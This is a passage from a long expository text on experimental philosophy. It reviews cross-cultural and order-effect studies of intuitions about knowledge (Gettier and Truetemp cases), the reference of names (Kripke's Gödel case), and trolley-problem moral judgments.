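To separate the two meanings, Machery, Stich and their colleagues adapted a question that Nagel's group had used. In their main story, Paul's wife has not come home from work. He phones a hospital and learns that a patient with her name is there after a car crash. The patient is a stranger, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital, so his belief that she is in hospital is true. Participants had to choose whether Paul knows his wife is in hospital or feels like he knows it but doesn't actually know it.

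In Rose, Machery and Stich's first study with this question, 245 people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan passed the comprehension check and agreed that Paul's belief was justified. Of these, 89.8% said that he doesn't actually know, and the figures for the four countries ranged from 86% to 95%. The same answer was chosen by 90.2% for a story about a false belief, but by only 6.9% for a story about ordinary knowledge. Based on these results, *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015) proposes that humans may have an innate and universal "core folk epistemology", an everyday understanding of knowledge that requires more than justified true belief.

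Results from four large industrial countries were weak evidence for a claim about everyone. In *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2017) presented Paul's story at 24 sites in 23 countries, in 17 languages. After excluding people who failed the comprehension question or thought that Paul's belief was unjustified, they had 2,230 participants. Many were not students, and the Colombian group came from the Nasa, an Indigenous people. Each participant first answered yes or no to whether Paul knew, and later chose between "he knew" and "he thought he knew, but he did not actually know".

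The two questions gave very different results. On the second, a clear majority denied knowledge at 23 of the 24 sites. The exception was a Bedouin group in Israel of about 20 people, too few to support any conclusion. On the first, the plain yes-or-no question, clear majorities denied knowledge in Portugal, Britain, the United States, Brazil, China and South Korea, but clear majorities said Paul did know in France, Italy, Lebanon, Iran and the Bedouin group. At most of the other sites, neither answer had a clear majority. A researcher who had used only the first question could have reported a striking cultural difference, though the countries on each side share no obvious feature of geography or language.

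The same people answered both questions, so the change is not due to different samples. In France, most participants said that Paul knew, and then about two thirds of them said he only thought he knew. Protagonist projection explains this well, because Paul felt sure.

The second question may also push people towards denial. One of its answers explains how Paul could seem to know and yet not know, which hints at what the researcher has in mind. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman had earlier accused Nagel's group of biasing participants in this way. The control stories from the four-country study partly answer the objection. If the wording made people deny knowledge regardless of the facts, far more than 6.9% would have denied it in the ordinary case. But wording could have little influence on an easy case and still sway people who are unsure about a hard one. The real level of agreement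 about Paul probably lies between the two sets of answers.

### Agreement with room for differences

Most people at nearly every site denied that Paul knows, but the size of the majority varied a good deal. In Stich's count of the data, it ranged from 67% in France to 99% in Guangzhou, leaving out the Bedouin group. The differences between sites remained when Machery and colleagues controlled for age, gender, personality and scores on a test of reflective thinking. Gender made no detectable difference, although earlier reports had suggested that men and women judge Gettier cases differently. People who rated themselves as more conscientious were less likely to deny knowledge. Nobody has a good explanation for this, and it is hard to see why being more or less conscientious should make someone a better judge of what Paul knows.

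Because of this variation, Stich thinks it is too early for philosophers to stop worrying about culture. Suppose that every culture has a concept of knowledge that requires justification, truth, belief and some further condition that rules out at least some Gettier cases. Stich describes three ways this could be true. The further condition might be the same everywhere. Each culture might have one of a few conditions that human nature allows, much as some linguists think each language has one of a few possible grammatical rules. Or the condition might vary almost without limit. All three are compatible with a majority denying that Paul knows, but they predict different answers to other Gettier cases. Philosophers could ignore cultural differences only if the condition were the same everywhere.

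Stich leans towards one of the other two, partly because people at the same site often disagree. For example, a third of the French participants said that Paul knew. Stich argues that if the condition were the same for everyone, these people would have to be making some kind of mistake. But this is weak evidence for *cultural* differences, because if the condition differed between cultures, French participants should still mostly agree with each other. Testing the idea would require many different Gettier cases at many sites, and the large international studies have so far relied mainly on Paul's.

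Some evidence comes from cases other than Gettier cases. In *Cross-cultural Convergence of Knowledge Attribution in East Asia and the US*, Kim and Yuan tested whether East Asians share quirks that researchers had recently found in Americans' judgments about knowledge. In one story, Abigail sees a striped animal at the zoo and correctly says that it is a zebra. In another, she sees a stranger's lottery ticket and correctly says that it is a loser. Among Americans, 78% said that she knows about the zebra, but only 11% said that she knows about the ticket, although a lottery ticket is extremely likely to lose. Kim and Yuan found the same pattern among Koreans and Taiwanese who read the stories in their own languages. They also found patterns like the American ones for two other quirks, in studies that between them included people from mainland China.

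The samples were modest, and only 84 people took part in the Taiwanese version of the zebra study. The share of people who attributed knowledge also differed between countries in some cases. When Abigail saw the zebra in a field while driving past a farm, most Americans and Taiwanese said she knew what it was, but fewer than half of the Koreans did. Even so, people in these countries would be unlikely to share such an odd pattern if they had very different ideas about knowledge.

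### Luck and the choice of story

Another limitation of the car case studies is that they used only a Gettier case, with no matching story in which the person's belief is true without luck. If 85% of people say that Bob only believes, they may be responding to his luck or may be reluctant to credit anyone in such a story with knowledge.

A registered replication from 2024 had better controls, and a journal approved its plan before the main data collection. Student-led teams in 19 countries and territories, with 4,724 participants, set out to repeat an experiment that John Turri and two colleagues had published in 2015, rather than the car case. In the Gettier version, Darrel sees a certain kind of ground squirrel and identifies it correctly. He is lucky to be right, because almost all the other animals around belong to a different species that looks just like it. In the ordinary version there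 are no lookalikes, and in a third version Darrel mistakes a lookalike for that kind of squirrel.

Turri's group had found no significant difference between the first two versions. The new teams added matching stories about a barn and a diamond, and each participant read three stories, one in each version. Most participants also answered on a scale from 0 to 100 rather than choosing between two answers, in case the old format had hidden a difference of degree. As it turned out, people mostly used the ends of the scale, so the researchers converted the answers back into "knows" and "believes". The shares who attributed knowledge were:

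| Story | True belief without luck | Gettier case | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Barn | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| Diamond | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| All three | 57% | 43% | 18% |

The researchers report that the odds of people attributing knowledge were 1.86 times as high in the ordinary cases as in the Gettier cases. The difference looks smaller in percentages, at 57% against 43%. The smaller 2015 experiment had found a difference of about the same size in the same direction, but had too few participants to rule out chance. Wesley Buckwalter and Friedman therefore replied that the two sets of results were basically the same. Both sides can be right, since the size of the effect replicated but the conclusion that luck makes no difference did not.

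The choice of story affected people's judgments more than luck did. Luck lowered the share who attributed knowledge by 11 to 17 percentage points, but the ordinary squirrel and diamond stories differed by 36 points. Even when the diamond story involved no luck, most people denied that the woman in it knew what she was looking at. If the researchers had run only the Gettier version of that story, they would have found that 82% of people denied knowledge, and could easily have attributed the result to luck.

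Philosophers also disagree more about these cases than about Paul's. Darrel is looking at the animal his belief is about, and some philosophers think this is enough for knowledge, however many lookalikes are nearby. The modest effect of luck here is therefore no reason to doubt the larger majorities in the earlier studies.

The replication is weaker evidence about cultural differences than its size suggests. Participants' overall readiness to attribute knowledge hardly varied between sites, but the main analysis did not test whether luck had the same effect at each one. Almost a third of the participants were in the United States, most of the rest were in Europe, and only 141 were in Taiwan or Singapore. The researchers also had to exclude almost half of the people surveyed, mostly for failing a question about what happened in the stories.

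### Knowledge when more is at stake

The form of the question also matters in a debate about whether people need more evidence to know something when a mistake would be more serious for them. Suppose Anna has checked the timetable once and correctly believes that her train leaves at nine. A researcher could tell one group that she is travelling to a lunch and another that she is travelling to an urgent operation, then ask both whether she knows when the train leaves. This is an "evidence-fixed" question, because Anna's evidence is the same in both versions. With an "evidence-seeking" question, the researcher instead asks how many times Anna needs to check the timetable before she knows.

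In *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, Porter, Barr and colleagues (2025) asked both kinds of question in 17 populations, including Indigenous groups, spanning 11 countries and 14 languages. Across cultures, they found no evidence that stakes affected answers to the evidence-fixed question, which fits a 2019 study of 16 countries by David Rose and others. But stakes did affect answers to the evidence-seeking question, which nobody had previously tested across cultures.

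Porter and colleagues see a tension between people's beliefs about when it is appropriate to say that someone knows and their judgments about an actual person. Another possibility is that people hear "How many times does she need to check before she knows?" as a question about how many times she *should* check. They could then consistently ask for more checks before an operation and still say that Anna knew after the first. Neither explanation attributes the difference in answers to culture. As with Paul's story, the choice of question had a larger effect than the country where it was asked.

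### The Gödel case

The other early finding concerned names. In his lectures *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined that an unknown man called Schmidt, not Kurt Gödel, proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, the theorem that made Gödel famous. After Schmidt died, Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. Suppose someone has heard nothing about Gödel except that he proved the theorem. When this person says "Gödel", are they talking about Schmidt, who proved it, or about the man who stole it?

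The case separates two theories of reference. According to descriptivism, a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it, which here is Schmidt. According to the causal-historical theory, someone first gives the name to a person, and others pass it on. The name keeps referring to that person, here the thief, whatever later speakers believe about him. Kripke thought it obvious that the speaker is talking about the thief, and many philosophers took this as strong evidence against descriptivism.

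Machery, Ron Mallon, Nichols and Stich (2004), in *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style*, gave two stories of this kind, in English, to 31 Western students at Rutgers and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. In the Gödel story, all John has learned about Gödel in college is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Students had to say whether John, when he uses the name, is talking about the person who discovered the proof or the person who got hold of the manuscript and claimed credit for it. Students got one point for each answer that agreed with Kripke's, for a maximum of 2. The average score was 1.13 at Rutgers and 0.63 in Hong Kong, which means that about 57% and 32% of the answers agreed with Kripke's.

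The researchers had predicted a gap in this direction from the same work by Nisbett that the car study was based on, since the causal-historical theory emphasizes causes. But the gap appeared in only one type of case. They found no significant difference with another pair of Kripke's stories, in which the description that speakers associate with a name fits nobody.

As in the car case, the sample was small, at 72 students, but this time the result held up in further tests. In 2021, Noah van Dongen and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of the studies that had repeated the test. They found an overall difference in the original direction, though its size varied across studies.

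### Whether the question was ambiguous

Much of the debate has been about what the Gödel question means. One worry is that it doesn't make clear whose point of view to take. The story tells us that "the person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic" is Schmidt, but John thinks this person is Gödel. A reader who takes John's point of view could therefore choose the first answer and mean *Gödel*. Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood (2011) specified whose point of view participants should take, and found that this changed Americans' answers. In 2015, with two colleagues, they compared Americans with Japanese people and found that the groups still differed when the wording made the point of view clear.

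Another worry, raised by Kirk Ludwig and Max Deutsch, was that what a name refers to can differ from what a speaker is trying to talk about. If you mistake Smith for Jones in the distance and say "Jones is raking leaves", the name still refers to Jones, although in a sense you are talking about Smith. Only the name's reference matters to the two theories, but the question asked whom John is "talking about". Machery, Sytsma and Deutsch (2015) therefore told participants to answer regardless of whom John might intend to be talking about, and the cultural difference remained.

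The philosopher Genoveva Martí objected on different grounds, arguing that the question invites people to theorize about reference, whereas philosophers need evidence of how people use names. Researchers can come closer to this by asking people whether a sentence is true. If someone in the story says that Gödel was a thief, a person who takes the name to refer to Schmidt should say that this is false. Jincai Li and colleagues (2018) used such a task with children and adults in the United States and China. They found the cultural difference again, and it was already present at age seven.

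The main evidence against a cultural difference comes from Barry Lam (2010), who tested Cantonese speakers in Cantonese, using different stories, and found that they mostly answered as Kripke would. Edouard Machery and his colleagues, who ran the original study, replied by translating the Gödel story into Chinese, and got answers much like the ones they had got in English. So the difference does not depend on Chinese speakers having to read English, but it may well depend on details of the story.

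These studies make it unlikely that ambiguity explains the whole difference, but they show that it affects the numbers. Wording that makes the point of view clear can move many people from one theory's answer to the other's, so the original percentages are a poor measure of how many people in either country are descriptivists.

### What the evidence supports for knowledge and for reference

The evidence no longer supports a split between East and West in judgments about knowledge. The original car result came from a study with 23 students in each Asian group, and larger studies have not found it. When the question separates knowing from feeling sure, most people in almost every population studied so far deny that Paul knows. This is good evidence that, in a wide range of cultures, people ordinarily take knowledge to require more than justified true belief, and it fits Bealer's view that people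 broadly agree about elementary cases. It is weaker evidence that people in all these cultures share the same further requirement. The size of demographic differences across philosophy as a whole is a separate dispute.

Critics of the case method can also point out that, in the studies of knowledge, answers change with the story and the form of the question, sometimes by more than they change with culture. Some of this variation is harmless, because a question that lets people read "knew" as "felt sure" doesn't properly measure what they think about knowledge. But the 36-point gap between the squirrel and diamond stories is harder to explain away, because in both the person has a true belief and no luck is involved.

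The cultural difference in judgments about reference appears to be real, though its size is uncertain. The disagreement within each culture may be just as important. Even at Rutgers, only 57% of the answers agreed with Kripke's. If the question has a single correct answer and the two groups are the same size, then by the method from the previous section, their average accuracy is at most about 56%, whichever theory is right. For Paul's story, about 80% of people worldwide denied knowledge on the clearer question, so average accuracy is at most about 80%.

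A defender of Kripke could say that names work differently in the two communities, so each group is right about its own names, or that the case is too complicated to count as elementary. The first reply would limit Kripke's conclusion to some languages or speakers. The second is awkward because philosophers have treated the Gödel case as a clear counterexample for decades. Anyone who still uses the case against descriptivism needs to explain why so many people, including a large minority of the American students, gave the descriptivist answer.

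## Cultural differences in moral judgments

Much of the research on cultural differences in moral judgment uses trolley cases, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. There are several versions of the case. People in different countries rank them in nearly the same order of acceptability, but the share of people who approve of acting in each one differs a good deal between countries.

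### The trolley cases

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) used three versions of the trolley problem. In each, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people on a railway track, and a man in blue can save them.

- Switch: he can flip a switch that sends the boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person.
- Loop: he can flip the same switch, but the side track loops back towards the five. They survive only because the boxcar hits the one person on the side track and grinds to a halt.
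- Footbridge: he is standing on a bridge over the track beside a large person. If he pushes this person off, the boxcar will hit them and slow down before it reaches the five.

In each case, acting would kill one person and save five, but many philosophers think the man may flip the switch in the first case and may not push in the last. One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The plan in the switch case would work just as well if the side track were empty, whereas the plan in the footbridge case works only because the boxcar hits someone. The loop case is harder to classify because the boxcar must hit someone for the plan to work, as in the footbridge case, but nobody pushes anyone.

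### Ranking and level in 42 countries

Awad and colleagues posted the cases in ten languages on the Moral Machine, a popular website about the ethics of self-driving cars. Visitors saw the three cases in random order, since order can affect the answers, and chose what the man in blue should do in each. Between June 2017 and March 2019, 70,000 people from 42 countries judged all three cases, with at least 200 from each country.

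Averaged across countries, 81% of participants chose to act in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Earlier findings on the loop case were less clear. In two of the 19 countries covered by one project, a larger share of participants chose to act in the loop case than in the switch case, but the difference was not significant and the samples were small, with a median of 39 people per case. The larger samples had no such exceptions.

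The level of approval, however, varied between countries, especially within Asia. The United States was among the Western countries most willing to accept the sacrifice, while China and Japan were among the least willing Eastern countries. Awad and colleagues point out that studies comparing only the United States with China or Japan may therefore have exaggerated the difference between East and West.

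The samples were not representative. Among the roughly 20,000 people who filled in an optional survey, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. This makes the levels less trustworthy than the ranking. If the website attracted students in one country and older people in another, their levels could differ for reasons unrelated to culture, especially since younger generations are more willing to accept the push. The ranking is less vulnerable to this problem because every participant judged all three cases.

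To explain why approval levels differed between countries, Awad and colleagues looked at relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Research in Western countries has found that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, so endorsing it might be riskier where lost friends are hard to replace. Approval was indeed higher in countries with more relational mobility, with correlations from 0.56 to 0.67 for the three cases. The association remained after controlling for individualism, wealth and religiosity, but it was driven mostly by the Asian countries, and some other difference between countries could still explain it.

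If the explanation is right, it helps the critics of the case method, because how easy it is to make friends in Tokyo has no bearing on whether the man should push. Awad and colleagues allow that social pressure might only stop people from stating an unpopular view, in which case their answers would be poor evidence of their intuitions. But they also suggest that the pressure could change what people find morally thinkable, which would affect the intuitions themselves.

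The averages also limit how many people can share the philosophers' usual pair of verdicts, which is to flip the switch but not push. In a country with exactly the average figures, 81% would flip the switch and 51% would push, so the share giving this pair must be between 30% (the difference between those figures) and 49% (everyone who would not push). Although the ranking is universal, fewer than half of the people in such a country gave the verdicts that the doctrine of double effect is meant to explain. If the footbridge question has a single correct answer, average accuracy on it is at most about 51%.

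The question may have caused some of this disagreement. Respondents had two options for what the man *should* do, so anyone who thought flipping the switch was permissible but not required had no way to say so.

### Personal force and intention

A shared ranking suggests that people everywhere respond to some of the same features of the cases. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tested two possible features in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*. The first is personal force, which the agent uses when they kill someone by their own physical effort, for example by pushing them off a bridge rather than dropping them through a trapdoor by remote control. The second is intention, which here means that the death is needed to save the others, not just a side effect. In 2009, Joshua Greene and colleagues had found that people judged the sacrifice less acceptable when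 it involved personal force, and that intention mattered more when personal force was also present.

Bago and colleagues repeated these experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, which they grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. Each participant rated one trolley case and one case with the same structure about a speedboat and people drowning at sea. The scale ran from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). Personal force lowered the average rating by this many points:

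| Cluster | Trolley case | Speedboat case |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| Southern | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Western | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The effect was therefore present in every cluster, and if anything it was smallest in the West, where researchers first found it.

The evidence that intention matters more when the agent uses personal force was less even across regions. Bago and colleagues report this evidence as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. For the trolley cases, the factor was about 150 billion in the West, 9.4 in the South and 0.6 in the East. A factor close to 1 is weak evidence either way, so the Eastern result does not show that people there lack this pattern. The Eastern sample was also much smaller, at 323 people to the West's 2,971.

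These samples were small because the researchers excluded 80.6% of participants from the main analysis. More than half of participants already knew about such dilemmas, and many failed attention checks. When the researchers included the people who knew the dilemmas, the effect of personal force persisted in all three clusters. The evidence about intention became very strong in the South but remained inconclusive in the East. Bago and colleagues had also expected both effects to be stronger in more collectivist cultures, but found no strong association.

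According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, people in all 45 countries studied were more willing to accept the sacrifice in the switch case than in the footbridge case. Together with the Moral Machine data, this makes it very unlikely that only Westerners rank the cases this way.

Moral intuitions could be unreliable even if personal force affects them in every culture. It is hard to see why killing someone by pushing them should be worse than killing them through a trapdoor for the same purpose. If it is not worse, then people all over the world make the same mistake, and comparing cultures could never reveal it.

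### Differences in level between particular groups

Recent work has also found that cultures rank the cases similarly but differ in how much they accept the sacrifice. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, compared 94 English and 94 Chinese participants, each of whom read the cases in their first language. (People tend to accept more sacrifice when they read in a second language.) The participants rated how likely they would be to act, and estimated how many people out of 100 would find the act morally acceptable.

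Both groups were more willing to flip the switch than to push. The Chinese participants were less willing than the English to flip the switch, but the groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to push. The samples were small and the Chinese participants were younger, averaging 27 years old compared with 40, so this study alone is weak evidence. But Henrik Ahlenius and Torbjörn Tännsjö found a similar pattern in 2012 with samples of about 1,000 people per country: 81% of Americans and 52% of Chinese participants would flip the switch, while 39% and 22% would push.

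Jiang and Harvey found no significant difference between the two groups in how many other people they expected to approve. They suggest that Chinese participants may care more about those who would object. In an earlier study by other researchers, Chinese participants who would leave the switch alone most often explained that they had no right to intervene. This is a moral reason that many Western philosophers would recognize, and it suggests that people who refused to flip the switch understood the case but weighed it differently.

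Cultural differences also extend beyond the contrast between East and West. Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, report high acceptance of sacrificing one person for the greater good among people in Nicaragua who live by small-scale farming. By contrast, *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which Indigenous participants in the Yalimo valley in Papua, Indonesia, were less willing than Canadians to make such a sacrifice.

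### Intentions in small-scale societies

Judgments about deliberate and accidental harm are harder for a defender of intuition to dismiss than answers to trolley cases, which are strange and may reveal little about ordinary moral judgment. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions*, studied how people in ten societies judged someone who had done wrong either deliberately or accidentally. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders, farmers or fishers. The other two, Los Angeles and the rural Ukrainian community of Storozhnitsa, were Western.

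Live Science's *Right or Wrong?* reports that participants in a study across ten societies judged intentional acts about five times as severely as accidental ones. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and much less on the Fijian island of Yasawa and among the Hadza and the Himba, two African peoples. The societies also differed in how much weight they gave to mitigating circumstances. According to Medical Xpress (2016), all ten gave intent at least some weight. But Awad and colleagues, citing this study and a later one, write that the distinction between accidental and intentional wrongs disappears in some small-scale societies.

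Barrett and colleagues conclude that the pattern found in industrialized societies may reflect fairly recent norms rather than an inherent feature of human moral judgment. If so, the finding also matters for the trolley cases, because the doctrine of double effect depends on what the agent intends.

Other explanations are possible. The review *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere sometimes judge others only by what they did and what happened. For example, a driver who accidentally dents a parked car still owes the owner for the damage. People on Yasawa may treat more kinds of wrong in this way while still seeing, as Americans do, that an accident reveals less about a person's character. The two groups would then be answering different questions, with people on Yasawa judging what the wrongdoer owes and Americans judging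 how much to blame them. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber also criticized the study, writing in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* that he saw many serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses in it.

### Knobe, Stich and Machery on the whole record

In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Joshua Knobe argued that people's intuitions are surprisingly similar across demographic groups, citing 30 studies with a total of 12,696 participants. Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accused him of cherry-picking and listed 100 studies that had found differences. Knobe replied in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*.

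Knobe does not deny that groups differ, but he claims that odd patterns first found among Western adults keep turning up in other groups, even where nobody would have expected them. In his best-known example, an agent foresees a side effect but does not care about it. Adults are more inclined to say that the agent brought it about intentionally if it is harmful than if it is helpful. Children show the same asymmetry at age four, about when they first understand that someone can cause an effect without caring about it.

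Another of his examples concerns moral disagreement. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked American students about two people with opposite views on whether a particular act was wrong. The students were more willing to say that both could be right if one of the two came from another culture. Students in Singapore showed the same pattern. (If these students are right that both people can be correct, the calculations of average accuracy do not apply to such disagreements.)

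Ten of the studies on Stich and Machery's list found demographic differences in judgments about side effects, and Knobe's original paper mentioned none of them. The listed studies had over 40 million participants in total, but Stich and Machery acknowledge that this figure is misleading because three studies account for nearly all of it. The other 97 had about 93,000 participants, still far more than Knobe's 30 studies had. Stich and Machery also point out that, as far as they know, nobody had tried to replicate the cross-cultural and developmental studies Knobe relied on.

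Stich and Machery's list shows that Knobe left out a great deal, but it is a poor measure of how much cultures differ. Only 46 of the 100 entries give culture as a relevant factor. Many of the others concern personality, thinking style or philosophical training, and Knobe replies that he never meant to deny that these matter. The list even includes Kim and Yuan's failed replication of the Gettier car case, citing one of its footnotes. More importantly, the list has the opposite bias to Knobe's 30 studies. It includes only studies that found a difference, so it cannot show how often researchers looked for one and found none.

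### One study counted both ways

Some studies support both sides. Ivar Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019) surveyed 5,268 people at 21 sites on four continents about free will and moral responsibility, and analyzed data from 4,170 of them. Some participants considered a person in a deterministic universe, where earlier events settle everything that happens. Others considered a Frankfurt-style case, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In a typical example, a man decides on his own to commit a crime, but a hidden device would have made him commit it if he had hesitated. He could not have avoided the crime, although the device never intervened.

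The researchers found that the gap between answers to the two cases was substantially smaller in Asia than elsewhere. Stich and Machery therefore list the study as evidence of a cultural difference. Knobe accepts that the difference is real. But when he looked only at the deterministic universe in the public data, he found that nearly the same share of people in every region thought the person had free will. He counts this as strong evidence of similarity. He adds that more reflective participants were more likely to say that determinism rules out free will, in Asia as well as elsewhere.

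Both descriptions of the data are correct. If answers about the deterministic universe were nearly the same everywhere, but the gap between the two cases was smaller in Asia, then Asian participants must have answered the Frankfurt-style case differently, and Knobe's comparison leaves that case out. But a reader who knew only that Stich and Machery had listed the study would not know how closely the regions agreed about determinism.

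A disagreement can also disappear when researchers change a detail. Erin Robbins and colleagues tested Knobe's side-effect asymmetry in several countries and found it reversed in some places. In Samoa and Vanuatu, the person in the story was a High Chief. When the researchers made him a commoner, participants were much less inclined to say he had helped intentionally. Robbins and colleagues concluded that people in these cultures probably shared basic criteria for acting intentionally, but thought differently about chiefs. This study is also on Stich and Machery's list.

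In the debate at Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, a reader asked how large a difference has to be before it matters, and whether 53% and 57% should count as different answers. Knobe replied that he and his critics mostly agree about the size of the effects but disagree about their significance.

The significance of these differences depends on how a philosopher uses the cases. In Ahlenius and Tännsjö's study, participants in the United States and China were more willing to flip the switch than to push, by 42 and 30 percentage points respectively. This supports Knobe, and it would help a philosopher who argues only that the two acts differ morally. But a philosopher who uses the switch case as a counterexample to the view that killing is always wrong needs the verdict that flipping the switch is permissible, and Americans were 29 points more likely than Chinese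 participants to say they would flip it. If flipping it is either right for everyone or wrong for everyone, average accuracy across two equally large groups is at most about 67%.

Philosophers typically use cases in this second way, so the differences in level that Stich and Machery emphasize matter more for the reliability of the case method. The recurring patterns that Knobe emphasizes are better evidence about people's concepts. People in 42 countries ranked three trolley cases in the same order, which would be surprising if their moral concepts had little in common.

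Knobe thinks these patterns may have an innate basis, but he does not claim that this would make them trustworthy. He notes that a defender could take innateness as a sign that people everywhere share a concept, while a critic could say that innate intuitions about abstract questions are probably by-products of mechanisms that serve some other purpose. He also suggests that morality might be an exception to the similarity he finds elsewhere because parents often talk to their children about right and wrong but hardly ever teach them what to say about Gettier cases.

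## How the order and wording of cases change judgments

Order effects and framing effects are a bigger problem for defenders of intuition than differences between cultures. When people in different cultures give different answers, each person's own view may still be consistent. Order and framing effects suggest that the same person would have answered differently if the researcher had reordered or reworded the cases. Researchers usually test for these effects by randomly assigning people to different versions and comparing the groups. Most participants in the studies below had no training in philosophy, though researchers have found some of the same effects in professional philosophers.

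### The Truetemp case

The best-known order effect on judgments about knowledge involves Charles, the man who is always right about the temperature, without realizing it, because a falling rock rewired his brain. His story is a variant of one that the philosopher Keith Lehrer published in 1990. In Lehrer's version, a surgeon implants a tiny thermometer in the head of a Mr. Truetemp, together with a device that turns its readings into thoughts. Mr. Truetemp has no idea that it is there and accepts these thoughts without checking them. Lehrer held that he does not know the temperature. If so, the case refutes reliabilism about knowledge, which holds that a true belief counts as knowledge if a sufficiently reliable process produced it. (This is a separate view from Bealer's modal reliabilism, which is about intuitions.)

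In *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) gave students the story about Charles either first or after another story. One of the other stories was about a chemistry professor who clearly knows that mixing two floor cleaners creates a poisonous gas, because she has read so in a leading journal. Another was about Dave, the man with a "special feeling" about a coin toss, who clearly did not know how the coin would land. Students rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that Charles knows the temperature. The average was 2.8 when his story came first, 2.4 when it followed the professor's and 3.2 when it followed Dave's.

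Swain and colleagues concluded that philosophers should not rely on intuitions about this case as evidence against reliabilism. They also pointed out that Lehrer discusses clear examples of knowledge just before he introduces Mr. Truetemp, so he may have unintentionally influenced his readers. Two years later, Jennifer Wright reported a similar pattern using a yes-or-no question. After reading about the professor, 40% said that Charles knows, compared with 55% after reading about Dave.

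These results have not held up well. Ziółkowski (2019), in *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions*, reports three attempts to find the effect, one in Polish and two in English, all of which failed. Another team then ran three much larger replications, two with the falling rock and one with a nearly word-for-word copy of Lehrer's story:

| Version | People per group | Truetemp story first | After clear knowledge | After clear ignorance |
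|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling rock, average agreement (1 to 5) | 542 | 3.61 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Falling rock, share who say he knows | 185 | 39% | 41% | 57% |
| Implanted device, share who say he knows | 185 | 61% | 65% | 68% |

With the original scale, the professor's story lowered agreement by a trivial amount, and Dave's story did not raise it at all. The stories had no significant effect with Lehrer's own wording either, so he probably did not influence his readers in the way the critics suspected. The exception was in the second experiment, where agreement rose 18 points after Dave's story. The replicators lean towards calling this a false positive. But a gap this large would rarely arise by chance with groups of this size, so the effect may be real and depend on a particular combination of story and question. Even then, it would be a weak reason to doubt intuitions about knowledge in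 general.

The table also shows a larger difference that is unrelated to order. When the Truetemp story came first, 39% said that the man with the rewired brain knows the temperature, but 61% said so of the man with the device. The facts of the two cases differ, so this is not a framing effect. A surgeon designed the device to be accurate, while a rock rewired the other man's brain by accident. Lehrer's description also states that the process is reliable. But most untrained readers of Lehrer's own wording rejected his verdict that the man does not know, which is a bigger problem for his argument than the order effect.

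### Footbridge before switch

Order effects on moral judgments have held up much better, and the replicators of the Truetemp study advised critics of intuition to focus on them instead. In the trolley cases, judging the footbridge case first makes people less willing to approve of flipping the switch, but judging the switch case first hardly changes their view of pushing the man.

In *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) found this pattern in several earlier studies, including some whose researchers had not been looking for it. In one, by Alessandro Lanteri and colleagues, 94% of participants found it acceptable to flip the switch when that case came first, and 78% did when it came second. Just under half found the push acceptable, whichever case came first.

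Wiegmann and colleagues put three cases between the switch and the push, so that each case differed only a little from the next. Fifty people judged all five cases on a scale from 1 to 6, half starting with the switch and half with the push. The average rating for flipping the switch was 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last, so the order turned approval into disapproval. The push averaged 2.16 in both orders. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push, 17 also rejected the switch four cases later.

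The researchers suspect that the effect was so strong because no single step between cases gave people a good reason to change their minds. They did not test this by comparing gradual and abrupt sequences. But a later experiment, in which 172 people judged only the two main cases, found the same asymmetry in a milder form. *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* (Wiegmann and Waldmann, 2014) reports that the rating for the switch fell from 4.40 when it came first to 3.51 when it followed the push, while the rating for the push was 2.40 when it came first and 2.45 when it came second.

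### Why the effect runs one way

A wish to be consistent cannot be the whole explanation, because it should also have made people who had just approved of the switch more willing to approve of the push.

Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel more need to justify a prohibition than a permission. Parents usually have a reason ready when they forbid a child to play with knives, but they don't explain why the child is allowed to breathe. A participant who first rejects the push may therefore think of a principle, such as "You must not kill an innocent person", and then apply it to the switch, where an innocent person also dies. A participant who first approves of the switch has not needed a principle, and so has none to apply to the push.

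Another possibility is that the push provokes a strong emotion, which resists influence from other cases and affects how people judge the next one. Emotion may contribute, but the title of a more recent paper, *Sacrificing objects instead of persons: Order effects without emotional engagement*, indicates that strong emotion is not necessary for order effects.

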